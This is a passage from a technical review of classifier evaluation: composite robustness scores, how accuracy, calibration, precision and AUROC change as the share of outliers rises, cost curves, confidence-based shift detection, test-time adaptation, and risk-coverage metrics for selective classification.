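| Loss of accuracy | $1-A_p/A_{\text{clean}}$ | Undefined if clean accuracy is zero |
| Change in calibration | $\lvert\text{ECE}_p-\text{ECE}_{\text{clean}}\rvert$ | An improvement counts as damage |
| Loss of variety in the answers | $1-H_p/H_{\text{clean}}$ | Negative if the answers become more varied, which can offset lost accuracy |
| New mistakes | Weighted mix of the types of mistake among answers that were right before the damage | Someone has to choose a weight for each type |

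Models that don't report confidence get the average of the other three parts. Rehman and Shafique argue that this keeps all the models comparable, but it means the index measures different things for different models.

Two results on one chemistry set show how hard the index is to interpret. LLaVA-NeXT answered 39.4% of the questions correctly on clean images and averaged the same on damaged ones, so its score of 0.182 comes entirely from parts of the index other than accuracy. GPT-4.1 fell from 85.1% to 80.3% but got a better score, 0.100, and its loss of accuracy contributes at most 0.02 of that. Neither score would help a user who wants to know how often the model will be right on a blurred diagram. On another chemistry set, Claude Opus 4.7 got no clean questions right, which leaves the accuracy part undefined, yet the results table lists a score of 0.298.

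A companion score, for images cropped progressively from one side, has five equally weighted parts, one of which is the size of the crop. A crop that removes 60% of the image therefore adds 0.12 to the score, whatever the model answers. In one worked example, the score rises to 0.15 while the answer is still correct. Rehman and Shafique interpret this as an early sign of failure, but most of the rise may come from the size of the crop.

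To defend the index, they tried other weights, including ones that favoured accuracy or entropy, and the new scores correlated with the originals at about 0.95 to 0.99. Leaving out the crop size also made little difference. The choice of weights is therefore not the main problem. But all the alternatives combine the same kinds of components, so their agreement is no evidence that those components should be combined.

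Losses of accuracy and calibration need different repairs. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of networks for medical images, measured how much corruption reduced a network's ability to separate the classes and how much it worsened calibration. Across 43 cases, the correlation between the two losses was 0.63, so one accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other. On skin images, two networks remained good at separating the classes while their ECE rose by about 0.1. Recalibration could reduce that error, but it cannot restore a lost ability to separate the classes. A score that combined the two losses would give similar numbers to networks with quite different problems.

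Even for a single measure, one average is enough to rank two classifiers only if their error curves don't cross. A classifier that makes fewer errors than another at every level of every corruption has a lower average error under any positive weights. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights. Classifiers A and B from the fog example tie when the five levels count equally. If 80% of foggy photographs are at levels 1 and 2, in equal numbers, and the rest are at level 5, A's error rate is 32% and B's is 28%. If level 5's share rises to 40%, with the rest still split equally between levels 1 and 2, A's error rate is 39% and B's is 43.5%.

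Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy, with each corruption weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the real world. The mCE instead divides the error on each corruption by AlexNet's and weights all corruptions equally, which is reasonable for a public benchmark not designed for a particular user. A hospital or satellite operator can do better by estimating how often each corruption occurs in its own data. If it has no such estimates, the separate curves are more useful than any average of them.

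## How reliability changes as the proportion of outliers rises

If the kind and severity of the outliers stay fixed, accuracy and mean confidence change linearly with the proportion of outliers, π, so measurements at two proportions are enough to draw each line. Precision and calibration error change nonlinearly, so their values on a test set can be misleading if outliers are rarer or more common when the classifier is used.

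### Why accuracy and confidence follow straight lines

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, treat the inputs as a mixture: each one is an outlier with probability π and an ordinary, in-distribution input with probability 1 − π. Suppose the classifier judges every input separately, so that its answer to one photograph doesn't depend on the others. Its expected accuracy on the mixture is then

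$$A(\pi)=(1-\pi)\,A_{\text{in}}+\pi\,A_{\text{out}}$$

where $A_{\text{in}}$ is its accuracy on ordinary inputs and $A_{\text{out}}$ its accuracy on outliers. This is a straight line from $A_{\text{in}}$ at π = 0 to $A_{\text{out}}$ at π = 1. The same formula works for mean confidence, and for any other measure that is an average over single answers, such as the Brier score where it is defined.

Suppose the cat, chicken and dog classifier has 95% accuracy and 95% mean confidence on ordinary photographs. The outliers are bicycles and other inputs from new classes, on which it has 0% accuracy and 80% mean confidence.

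| Outlier proportion π | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| 0.05 | 90.25% | 94.25% | 4 points |
| 0.2 | 76% | 92% | 16 points |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 87.5% | 40 points |
| 1 | 0% | 80% | 80 points |

At π = 0.2, accuracy has fallen by 19 points and confidence by only 3. Someone watching only mean confidence could easily miss the change.

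Two end points determine the whole plot, so there is little reason to build test sets with 5%, 10% or 20% outliers. Measuring the two groups separately and calculating the rest is usually more accurate. A mixed test set of 10,000 photographs with π = 0.01 contains only 100 outliers, so its result is a poor measure of performance on outliers. The calculation also gives the largest tolerable proportion of outliers. If the classifier above must be right at least 90% of the time, then $0.95(1-\pi)\ge 0.90$, and π can be at most about 5.3%.

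The proportion of outliers, π, may be unknown when the classifier is in use. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) treats the proportion as unknown (its $\pi_{\text{in}}$ is the share of ordinary inputs, which is $1 - \pi$ here). The line also applies to only one kind of outlier. If fog becomes thicker as it becomes more frequent, $A_{\text{out}}$ falls while π rises, and accuracy drops faster than the line does.

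### Precision and AUROC

Suppose a detector flags 95% of outliers and also, wrongly, 5% of ordinary inputs. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are outliers, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

With π = 0.01, a stream of 10,000 inputs contains 100 outliers. The detector flags 95 of them along with 495 ordinary inputs, so only about 16% of the inputs it flags are outliers.

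| Outlier proportion π | Flagged inputs that are outliers | Unflagged inputs that are ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16% | 99.95% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 95% |

The last column also shows precision. Franc and colleagues count ordinary inputs as the positive class, so their precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ordinary, and it falls as outliers become more common. Readers therefore need to check which class a paper calls positive before comparing precision figures.

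AUROC for separating outliers from ordinary inputs doesn't change as the proportion of outliers rises, because it compares one random member of each group. A common alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against recall, the share of positives found. A useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5 at any π, but its AUPRC equals the proportion of inputs that are positives. With outliers as positives, its AUPRC would be 0.01 in a stream with 1% outliers and 0.5 in a stream with 50%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, notes that a surplus of outliers raises AUPRC when outliers are the positives and lowers it when ordinary images are.

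Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer when one group is rare. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests outlier detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, recommends AUROC as the main measure and AUPRC as a secondary one. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects the common claim that AUROC is too optimistic when positives are rare, because its meaning never changes, and says that whether a measure should depend on prevalence depends on context. That seems right, since AUROC suits comparing detectors across benchmarks, but whoever checks the alarms needs to know the precision at the π they will face.

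AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones does change with π, and it changes fastest when π is small. New-class outliers add wrong answers but no right ones, so the combined AUROC is an average of the AUROC against ordinary mistakes and the AUROC against outliers, weighted by each group's share of the wrong answers. In the animal example, 5% of ordinary answers are wrong, so outliers make up 51% of all wrong answers at π = 0.05 and 83% at π = 0.2. If the AUROC is 0.90 against ordinary mistakes and 0.75 against outliers, the combined figure falls to 0.82 at π = 0.05 and 0.775 at π = 0.2, which is close to its lower limit of 0.75.

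Selective risk, the error rate among the inputs a classifier does answer, also changes with the proportion of outliers, π. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) found that plain confidence fell furthest behind a trained alternative when the test inputs mixed in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples.

### How outliers can improve calibration error

Calibration error can fall as outliers are added. Take a group of answers with a confidence of 80%, and suppose 90% of the ordinary ones are right and none of the outliers are. Without outliers, the classifier is underconfident by 10 points in this group. If a share $q$ of the group are outliers, its accuracy is $0.9(1-q)$ and the gap is

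$$|0.8-0.9(1-q)|=|0.9q-0.1|$$

The gap is zero at $q=1/9$ and returns to 10 points at $q=2/9$. When every answer has 80% confidence, $q$ equals π. Otherwise, $q$ depends on how many outliers receive a confidence near 80%.

At $q=1/9$, accuracy has dropped from 90% to 80%, but the group is perfectly calibrated because the underconfidence on ordinary inputs cancels out the overconfidence on outliers. A tester who tracked only calibration error would therefore record an improvement.

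The ECE over all groups has a simple general shape. With fixed confidence bins, let $a_m$ be the overconfidence in bin $m$ on ordinary inputs, multiplied by the share of ordinary answers in that bin, and let $b_m$ be the same quantity for outliers. Then, apart from sampling error,

$$\text{ECE}(\pi)=\sum_m\bigl|(1-\pi)\,a_m+\pi\,b_m\bigr|$$

Each term is the absolute value of a straight line, so the ECE can fall and then rise, but it can't rise above the straight line between its end points. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated in every bin on ordinary inputs, all the $a_m$ are zero and the ECE is a straight line. The ECE can also fall without any cancelling if the classifier is less overconfident on outliers than on ordinary inputs. For example, if a classifier has 95% confidence and 50% accuracy on ordinary inputs, and 40% confidence on new-class outliers, the ECE drops steadily from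 45 points at π = 0 to 40 points at π = 1.

A calibration error measured on a mixture therefore applies only to that mixture. For instance, *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) computed calibration error on 5,000 ordinary images and 5,000 outliers together, so π was 0.5. On such a set, a classifier that is right on 90% of ordinary images and always reports 45% confidence would have no calibration error, but its error on the ordinary images alone would be 45 points. Reporting the error separately for each group avoids this problem.

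### Cost curves

Two classifiers' accuracy lines can cross, so the better choice can depend on the proportion of outliers. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2006) builds a method on this for ordinary two-class problems. It plots error rate against the share of inputs in the positive class, $p$. A classifier's line runs from its false positive rate (FP) at $p=0$, where every input is negative, to its false negative rate (FN) at $p=1$. On one set of Japanese credit applications, the lines for a decision tree and a much simpler one-question rule crossed at $p=0.445$. The tree made fewer errors than the rule below that share and more above it.

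The proportion of each class in a test set may differ from the proportion in use. One DNA dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, although the real ratio is closer to 1 in 20. Many outlier benchmarks have the same problem, since outliers often make up half of their examples.

When one kind of mistake costs more than the other, both axes change. Let $C_{\text{FN}}$ be the cost of missing a positive and $C_{\text{FP}}$ the cost of a false alarm. The horizontal axis becomes

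$$x=\frac{p\,C_{\text{FN}}}{p\,C_{\text{FN}}+(1-p)\,C_{\text{FP}}}$$

and the vertical axis becomes the expected cost as a fraction of the worst possible, in which every answer is wrong:

$$y=\text{FN}\cdot x+\text{FP}\cdot(1-x)$$

The plot is still a straight line between the same two end points. It shows only relative costs, so calculating the expected loss in dollars requires knowing the actual dollar costs.

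Two further lines show when a classifier is worth using. Always answering "negative" gives the diagonal $y=x$, and always answering "positive" gives $y=1-x$. A classifier's operating range is where its line lies below both. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a published experiment that had compared methods at cost ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1. For one method, even the best decision tree at each point gave an operating range of only 0.28 to 0.75. The 5:1 and 10:1 tests fell outside this range, so always giving the same answer would have done better in those tests.

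Petty (2025), in *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*, proposes cost curves for defence testing, in work sponsored by the US Army. In the example, classifiers separate targets from non-targets, and the aim is to choose the one with the lowest cost under the expected conditions of use, instead of the most accurate one on a single test set. Petty also gives a version with the proportion of targets on the horizontal axis, which is easier to read, but its lines bend when the two kinds of error have different costs. If a missed target costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the line for a classifier with a 10% false positive rate and a 30% false negative rate is already halfway between those two rates when only 10% of inputs are targets.

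Petty makes a similar change to an existing "safety score", which weights a classifier's right and wrong answers by their importance. The original score uses counts from one dataset, so it applies only to that dataset's class proportions, while Petty's version takes the expected proportions as an input. The cost-curve examples use hypothetical classifiers, so they show how the plots would be used but are not evidence that the plots lead to better choices in the field.

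Neither source applies cost curves to outliers, but they can be adapted by treating outliers as the positive class, replacing $p$ with π, and counting a missed outlier as a false negative. The detector with 5% errors in both groups then has a flat line at $y=0.05$ and an operating range from 0.05 to 0.95. With equal costs, it is worse than no detector when fewer than 5% of inputs are outliers, because its false alarms outnumber the outliers it catches. If missing an outlier costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the detector is better than no detector once π exceeds 0.26%. This version ignores the classifier's mistakes on ordinary inputs and, like the accuracy line, assumes that the kind of outlier stays the same.

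### Detecting a rising proportion without labels

Plots against π are of limited use if nobody notices when π changes. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2019) proposes a test that needs only the classifier's confidence scores. It compares the scores from a whole batch of inputs with those from a reference set.

1. While conditions are known to be normal, record the classifier's confidence on a large set of images. No labels are necessary.
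2. Replace each new confidence by its rank among the reference scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0.3 means that 30% of the reference scores were lower. If nothing has changed, the new values spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. For each value in the batch, compare the share of the batch at or below it with the share expected under an even spread, and take the largest gap. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic.
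4. Raise an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold, which depends on the batch size $m$ and the accepted false alarm rate α:

$$\theta\approx\sqrt{\frac{-\tfrac12\ln(\alpha/2)}{m}}$$

For example, a batch of three images with values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has a gap of 0.6, because the whole batch lies at or below 0.4 when only 40% of values should. The exact threshold for three images at a 1% false alarm rate is 0.83, so a gap of 0.6 does not trigger an alarm. For 1,000 images the threshold is 0.051.

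The mixture formula shows how the test depends on π. Let $F(z)$ be the share of ordinary inputs with confidence at or below $z$, and $G(z)$ the same share for outliers. The stream has $(1-\pi)F(z)+\pi G(z)$, which differs from the reference by

$$(1-\pi)F(z)+\pi G(z)-F(z)=\pi\,\bigl(G(z)-F(z)\bigr)$$

If the largest difference between $G$ and $F$ is $D$, the largest difference between the stream and the reference is $\pi D$. The expected distance therefore shrinks in proportion to $\pi$, apart from the noise in a finite batch. The threshold shrinks only as the inverse square root of the batch size, so the required batch size is proportional to $1/(\pi D)^2$ and quadruples when the proportion of outliers halves.

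The table assumes $D=0.5$ and a 1% false alarm rate. The third column lists the batch size at which the threshold equals the distance. Detection is still uncertain at that size, but a batch four times as large is enough to detect the change at least 99% of the time.

| Outlier proportion π | Distance πD | Batch at which threshold equals distance | Batch sufficient for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
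| 0.5 | 0.25 | 42 | 170 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 265 | 1,060 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1,060 | 4,240 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 106,000 | 424,000 |

The last row also requires a reference set much larger than the batch, because otherwise chance variation in the reference set would be as large as the effect. KS(conf) is therefore poorly suited to detecting 1% contamination, unless the classifier handles a great many inputs and slow detection is acceptable.

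Sun and Lampert tested five ImageNet networks, using 50,000 ordinary images as the reference. The outliers were video frames and images of ten animal classes that the networks had not been trained on. Outliers were hard to detect from single images. For the mixed animals, thresholding confidence could not achieve an AUROC above 0.68 on any network. With batches of 1,000 made up entirely of outliers and a 1% false alarm rate, KS(conf) detected every kind of outlier on every network.

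A simpler test, which raises an alarm when mean confidence is too low, did nearly as well on the mixed animals but completely missed four of the ten classes when each class appeared alone. One was the bobcat, on which the networks were more confident than on ordinary images. KS(conf) caught all four classes because it responds to any change in the distribution of confidence scores, including a rise. With batches as small as 30, it also detected a camera frozen on a single image, which can leave mean confidence normal.

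They also varied the share of outliers in batches of 1,000 and plotted the detection rate against it. For bats, every test worked reliably once the share passed some critical value. For bobcats, some tests worked, but others failed at every share. For blue whales, some tests needed a much higher share than others. Detection became perfect at lower shares with ResNet-50 than with the small network MobileNet. These results fit the formula, since the critical share depends on $D$, which depends on both the network and the outliers.

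Reliably detecting the mixed animals required batches of 1,000 to 5,000 images, even when every image was an outlier. If only a tenth of the images were mixed animals, the formula implies that batches would need to be about 100 times as large, which is more than the reference set could support.

An alarm doesn't show how many outliers there are or whether accuracy has fallen. If the other inputs are unchanged, the distance does give a lower bound on π, because $D$ can't exceed 1. For example, a true distance of 0.1 means at least 10% of the stream is different. Very large batches will trigger alarms for differences too small to matter. The test assumes independent images, so it isn't directly applicable to consecutive video frames. Someone who can manipulate every image could also keep the confidences looking normal.

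Besides tracking confidence, one can test whether the data's distribution has changed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shifts of different sizes that affected different fractions of the data. The best method used a pretrained classifier to reduce each input to a shorter list of numbers, then tested whether those numbers had the same distribution in the new data as in the old.

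### Classifiers that adapt to each batch

The straight line depends on the classifier judging each input separately. Some systems don't, because they adjust to incoming data, a technique called test-time adaptation. Tent, for example, updates part of the network to make its answers more confident. It also uses batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values by their mean and spread over the current batch. The label given to a cat photograph can then depend on how many bicycle photographs are in the same batch, and both $A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{out}}$ change with π.

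Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, measured the effect on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs mixed with corrupted images of new classes. The table gives accuracy on the known classes only. This accuracy would stay constant as the proportion of outliers rose if the classifier judged each input separately. UniEnt, OSTTA and SAR are adaptation methods that try to filter out unsuitable inputs.

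| Method | 25% outliers | 50% outliers | 75% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Tent | 7.2% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| UniEnt | 36.7% | 35.5% | 32.4% |
| OSTTA | 40.1% | 38.3% | 35.0% |
| SAR with batch normalization | 29.6% | 26.3% | 18.4% |

The unadapted network behaves as the derivation predicts. All the adapting networks get worse on known classes as outliers are added, although UniEnt and OSTTA remain far better than no adaptation. Li and Shelhamer's results for outlier detection are mixed, although they write that it consistently degrades. UniEnt's AUROC rises from 47.2% to 53.6%, while Tent's falls from 45.2% to 39.2%. Most of these values are at or below chance, so none of the methods detects outliers well here.

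Adding outliers doesn't always lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, UniEnt's best accuracy for corrupted images of known classes rose from 83.8% without outliers to 85.6% when half of each batch came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection.

The order of the stream also matters. Li and Shelhamer alternated batches of ordinary images with batches of outliers, so half the stream was outliers, as in the middle column. SAR with batch normalization scored 13.9% on this stream, compared with 26.3% when every batch was half outliers. Most other methods changed much less. For an adapting classifier, a plot against π should therefore state how the outliers were arranged in the stream, and a tester has to measure several proportions between the two end points instead of drawing a line between them.

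Other studies have found effects at both ends of the range. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) varied the ratio of outliers to ordinary images from 0.25 to 1.75, or π from 0.2 to 0.64. The AUROC of one method, STAMP, dropped sharply when outliers were few. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) varied the proportion of outliers from 10% to 90% and found that its own method's combined score for classification and outlier detection fell at 90%, though the method still beat the alternatives. A fixed classifier's AUROC between ordinary inputs and outliers would not depend on π, so if the AUROC changes with π by more than chance, that is a sign that the system doesn't judge inputs separately.

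### The breakdown point in robust statistics

The breakdown point in robust statistics also concerns a proportion of outliers, but it measures the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the value it would otherwise have. Suppose ten cats weigh 4 kg each and someone records one of them as 4,000 kg. The mean jumps to about 404 kg, and a larger error would move it further, so a single bad value can push the mean arbitrarily far. The median stays at 4 kg, and about half the values would have to be bad to move it without limit.

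Those outliers are in the data used to fit the estimate. In this section, π is the share of outliers among the inputs to a trained classifier, and these outliers can't change its weights. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore the same whether 1% or 99% of the inputs are bicycles. Overall accuracy falls steadily as π rises, without a breakdown at any particular proportion. The 5.3% limit in the animal example depends on the requirement of 90% accuracy and would change with that requirement. Sun and Lampert likewise distinguish detecting changed inputs in use from "robust learning", which deals with unreliable training data.

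Classifiers that adapt to incoming data blur the distinction between the data used for fitting and the data being classified. A breakdown point could be defined for them, but Li and Shelhamer's accuracy figures don't provide one. A breakdown point depends on the worst effect any outliers could have, and the figures cover only particular outliers at a few proportions.

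## Letting the classifier decline to answer

Many systems let a classifier pass difficult inputs to a person instead of answering everything. Its error rate then depends on which inputs it chooses to answer. Researchers call this selective classification, and the idea goes back at least to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. Under the usual rule, the classifier answers if its confidence reaches a threshold τ and declines otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) writes the two as

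$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb{E}[g],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell\, g]}{\mathbb{E}[g]}$$

where $g$ is 1 if the classifier answers and 0 if it declines, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A tester can replace $\ell$ with another loss, for example if some classes are rare and plain accuracy would mostly ignore them.

### A risk-coverage curve from ten answers

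Suppose the cat, chicken and dog classifier labels ten photographs. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident, then accepts them one at a time and recalculates the error rate after each.

| Answers accepted | Confidence of the last one | Last one right? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | No | 30% | 33% |
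| 4 | 0.92 | Yes | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.88 | Yes | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.81 | Yes | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.74 | Yes | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.66 | No | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.58 | Yes | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.45 | No | 100% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here a threshold of 0.74 would leave three photographs to a person and cut the error rate from 30% to 14%. A stricter threshold of 0.95 would raise the error rate, because one of the three most confident answers is wrong. The low-coverage end of any such curve is noisy because it depends on very few answers.

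An accuracy-rejection curve contains the same information, with accuracy on the vertical axis and the share of declined inputs on the horizontal axis. The point at 70% coverage and 14% risk becomes the point at 30% rejection and 86% accuracy.

A third plot puts the threshold on the horizontal axis and shows the accuracy of all answers with confidence at or above it. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) used it to test digit classifiers on a mixture of digits and unknown classes, where every confident answer on an unknown class lowers the curve. The plot can also show overconfidence, because answers above a threshold of 0.9 should be right at least 90% of the time, but in the example only three of the four are. Two classifiers may answer very different shares of the inputs at the same threshold, so comparing them also requires their coverage.

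When inputs shift, fixing the threshold and fixing the coverage can give different results. A risk-coverage curve for blurred photographs shows the risk when the classifier answers 70% of them, but reaching that coverage may require a new threshold, and a system in use keeps its old one. If the system's confidence drops on blurred inputs, it declines more of them, but if its confidence stays high, it answers about as many as before and makes more errors. To predict how the system will behave, a tester should therefore hold the threshold fixed and plot both coverage and selective risk against the severity of the shift.

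Coverage can also differ between groups of inputs. If a tenth of the photographs show chickens, an overall coverage of 86% could mean 90% for cats and dogs but only 50% for chickens. When the inputs are people, these differences affect who gets served. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while keeping its accuracy high. Reporting coverage for each group would show who is declined, but not whether the uncertainty is genuine.

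### Averaging over the whole curve

The most common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. For the ten photographs it is 0.187. The mistake at 0.95 confidence contributes 77% of this, and the mistake at 0.45 contributes 5%. A high-confidence mistake contributes more because it raises the risk at every coverage from the point where it is included, and raises it most at low coverage, where it is averaged with few other answers.

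Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this weighting is excessive and can reverse comparisons between classifiers. In a small example of such a reversal, classifiers A and B each answer ten questions. The second column lists the positions of their mistakes when the answers are sorted by confidence.

| Classifier | Positions of mistakes | Accuracy | AUROC, right against wrong | AURC |
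|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 |
| B | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 |

A is more accurate and ranks its answers better, but B has the better AURC. Traub and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between two real methods on CIFAR-10. For one of them, four confident mistakes out of 446 produced the first four peaks in the curve. Both methods made their most confident mistakes on ambiguous or mislabeled images, so AURC may also magnify errors in the test labels.

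Their alternative divides the accepted mistakes by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones. They call this the generalized risk. It is the chance that a random input leads to a wrong answer that nobody catches. The area under its curve, AUGRC, depends only on accuracy and AUROC when answers are simply right or wrong:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})+\tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2$$

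The score always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays fixed. By this formula, A scores 0.100 and B scores 0.165, so A ranks first. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence-scoring methods on five of six datasets.

The objection applies only to averaging selective risk. Traub and colleagues still recommend selective risk for a system with a fixed threshold, since a patient who receives an answer wants to know how often accepted answers are wrong. Generalized risk would be misleading there, because a classifier can reduce it to zero by declining everything. AUGRC seems the better choice for comparing methods in general, but when the required coverage is known, it makes more sense to compare them at that coverage.

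### The gap to ideal abstention

An ideal ranking would place every right answer above every wrong one. A classifier with accuracy $a$ would then make no mistakes up to coverage $a$, and beyond that its accuracy at coverage $c$ would be $a/c$. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) define the selective classification gap as the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. In the ten-photograph example, the ideal accuracy at 70% coverage is 100% and the actual accuracy is 86%, so the gap is 14 points. At 90% coverage the gap is zero, because the one answer left out is wrong.

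Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, set a classifier's coverage equal to its overall accuracy and measure its accuracy on the inputs it then answers. They call this the Trust Index. On ImageNet, the transformer network ViT had a slightly lower overall accuracy than the related SwinTran (83.3% against 84.4%) but a slightly higher Trust Index (0.906 against 0.901). The index is a doubtful basis for choosing between them, because each network is judged at a different coverage and the less accurate one is allowed to decline more inputs.

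Ao and colleagues also wrongly describe the ideal curve as that of a perfectly calibrated model. A classifier that gives every answer the same confidence can also be perfectly calibrated. Calibration helped little in their own results. On a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs, one calibration method cut the expected calibration error from 3.8% to 1.9%, but the Trust Index fell from 0.821 to 0.817.

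Rabanser and Papernot reach the same conclusion in more detail. They bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

- labels that nobody could predict from the input
- a model too simple for the task
- confidence that ranks the answers badly
- chance variation in a finite test set
- a remainder that includes imperfect training and distribution shift

Recalibration doesn't change the gap unless it changes how the answers rank by confidence, which temperature scaling rarely does. For example, an input with scores of −2, −3 and −3 has a higher confidence than one with scores of 0, −0.1 and −3 (0.58 against 0.51), but dividing all the scores by 3 reverses this (0.41 against 0.43). On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged, while an ensemble of five networks reduced it the most.

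A tester can check whether the ranking could be better by training a small second network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If the second network predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the classifier contains information that its confidence doesn't use. The second network offered little improvement on CIFAR-10, but it clearly beat ordinary softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs.

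Rabanser and Papernot drew accuracy-coverage curves for CIFAR-10 photographs at three levels of corruption, with 15 kinds of corruption mixed at each level, and for tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the shift grew, the curve fell further below its ideal. The ideal also falls as accuracy drops, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the wider gap. They conclude that declining the least confident answers no longer isolates the easy inputs.

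That conclusion may be a little too strong, because the gap can widen even if confidence ranks answers as well as before. In the AUGRC formula, the distance from the ideal is $(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})$. With AUROC fixed at 0.9, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 70% raises this distance from 0.005 to 0.021, because there are more mistakes to rank wrongly. Severe corruption can also make the right answer unknowable, and no method could close that part of the gap. Plotting AUROC at each severity level would help distinguish a worse ranking from a larger number of mistakes.

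### Robustness quantification

One response to shift is to replace confidence with another score. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, measure how much the classifier's probabilities could change before its answer would change. Their method suits generative classifiers, which estimate the joint probability $p(c,f)$ of a class $c$ occurring together with the input's features $f$. Let $d$ be the difference between the largest and second-largest joint probabilities. The classifier mixes its estimated distribution with an arbitrary one, and the smallest share of the arbitrary distribution that can overturn the answer is

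$$\varepsilon=\frac{d}{1+d}$$

Unlike confidence, this score is lower for rare inputs because their joint probability is low. Suppose two inputs each have a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, but the first combination of features has a probability of 0.1 and the second only 0.001. Confidence is the same for both, but their robustness scores are 0.074 and 0.0008, so the classifier would decline the second input first.

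Detavernier and De Bock compared this score, and a second version that alters each part of the model separately, with five measures of uncertainty. They used a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent within each class, on artificial data with three classes and four features. They trained on 25, 50 or 100 examples, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the training distribution coming from a random source unlike the test data. For each of the nine combinations, they trained 100 classifiers and averaged their curves of accuracy against the share of answers accepted.

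With 100 examples and no shift, the robustness scores were about as good as the uncertainty measures. The uncertainty measures became less useful as the training sets shrank and the shift grew. The robustness scores declined less, dropping considerably only with 25 examples and the largest shift. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on 25 examples has poor estimates for rare combinations of features, and the first robustness score ranks answers for those combinations near the bottom.

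The result is promising but hard to extend to photographs. The four features have only 72 combinations, whereas the probability of a whole image is difficult to estimate, as tests by Shafaei and colleagues showed. The experiment also shifted the training data and kept the test set the same, so it doesn't show how a single trained classifier performs as its inputs get worse.

### Selective risk with outliers

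New-class outliers raise selective risk because every accepted one is an error. Let the classifier accept a share $a$ of ordinary inputs, with an error rate of $e$ among them, and a share $b$ of outliers. (This $a$ is coverage on ordinary inputs, not accuracy.) If a proportion π of all inputs are outliers,

$$\text{selective risk}(\pi)=\frac{(1-\pi)\,a\,e+\pi\,b}{(1-\pi)\,a+\pi\,b}$$

The error rate on accepted inputs is the number of accepted mistakes divided by the number of accepted inputs. Suppose the classifier accepts 90% of ordinary photographs, is wrong on 2% of the ones it accepts, and accepts 30% of bicycles.

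| Outlier proportion π | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 26.5% | 15.9% |

Even though the classifier declines 70% of the bicycles, its selective risk almost triples when a tenth of the inputs are bicycles. The generalized risk is just the numerator of the selective risk, so it is linear in π, as accuracy is without abstention. Selective risk curves upwards because its denominator, the share of inputs the classifier answers, falls as π rises.

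The formula also gives the largest proportion of outliers that keeps selective risk at or below a limit $r$:

$$\pi_{\max}=\frac{a(r-e)}{a(r-e)+b(1-r)}$$

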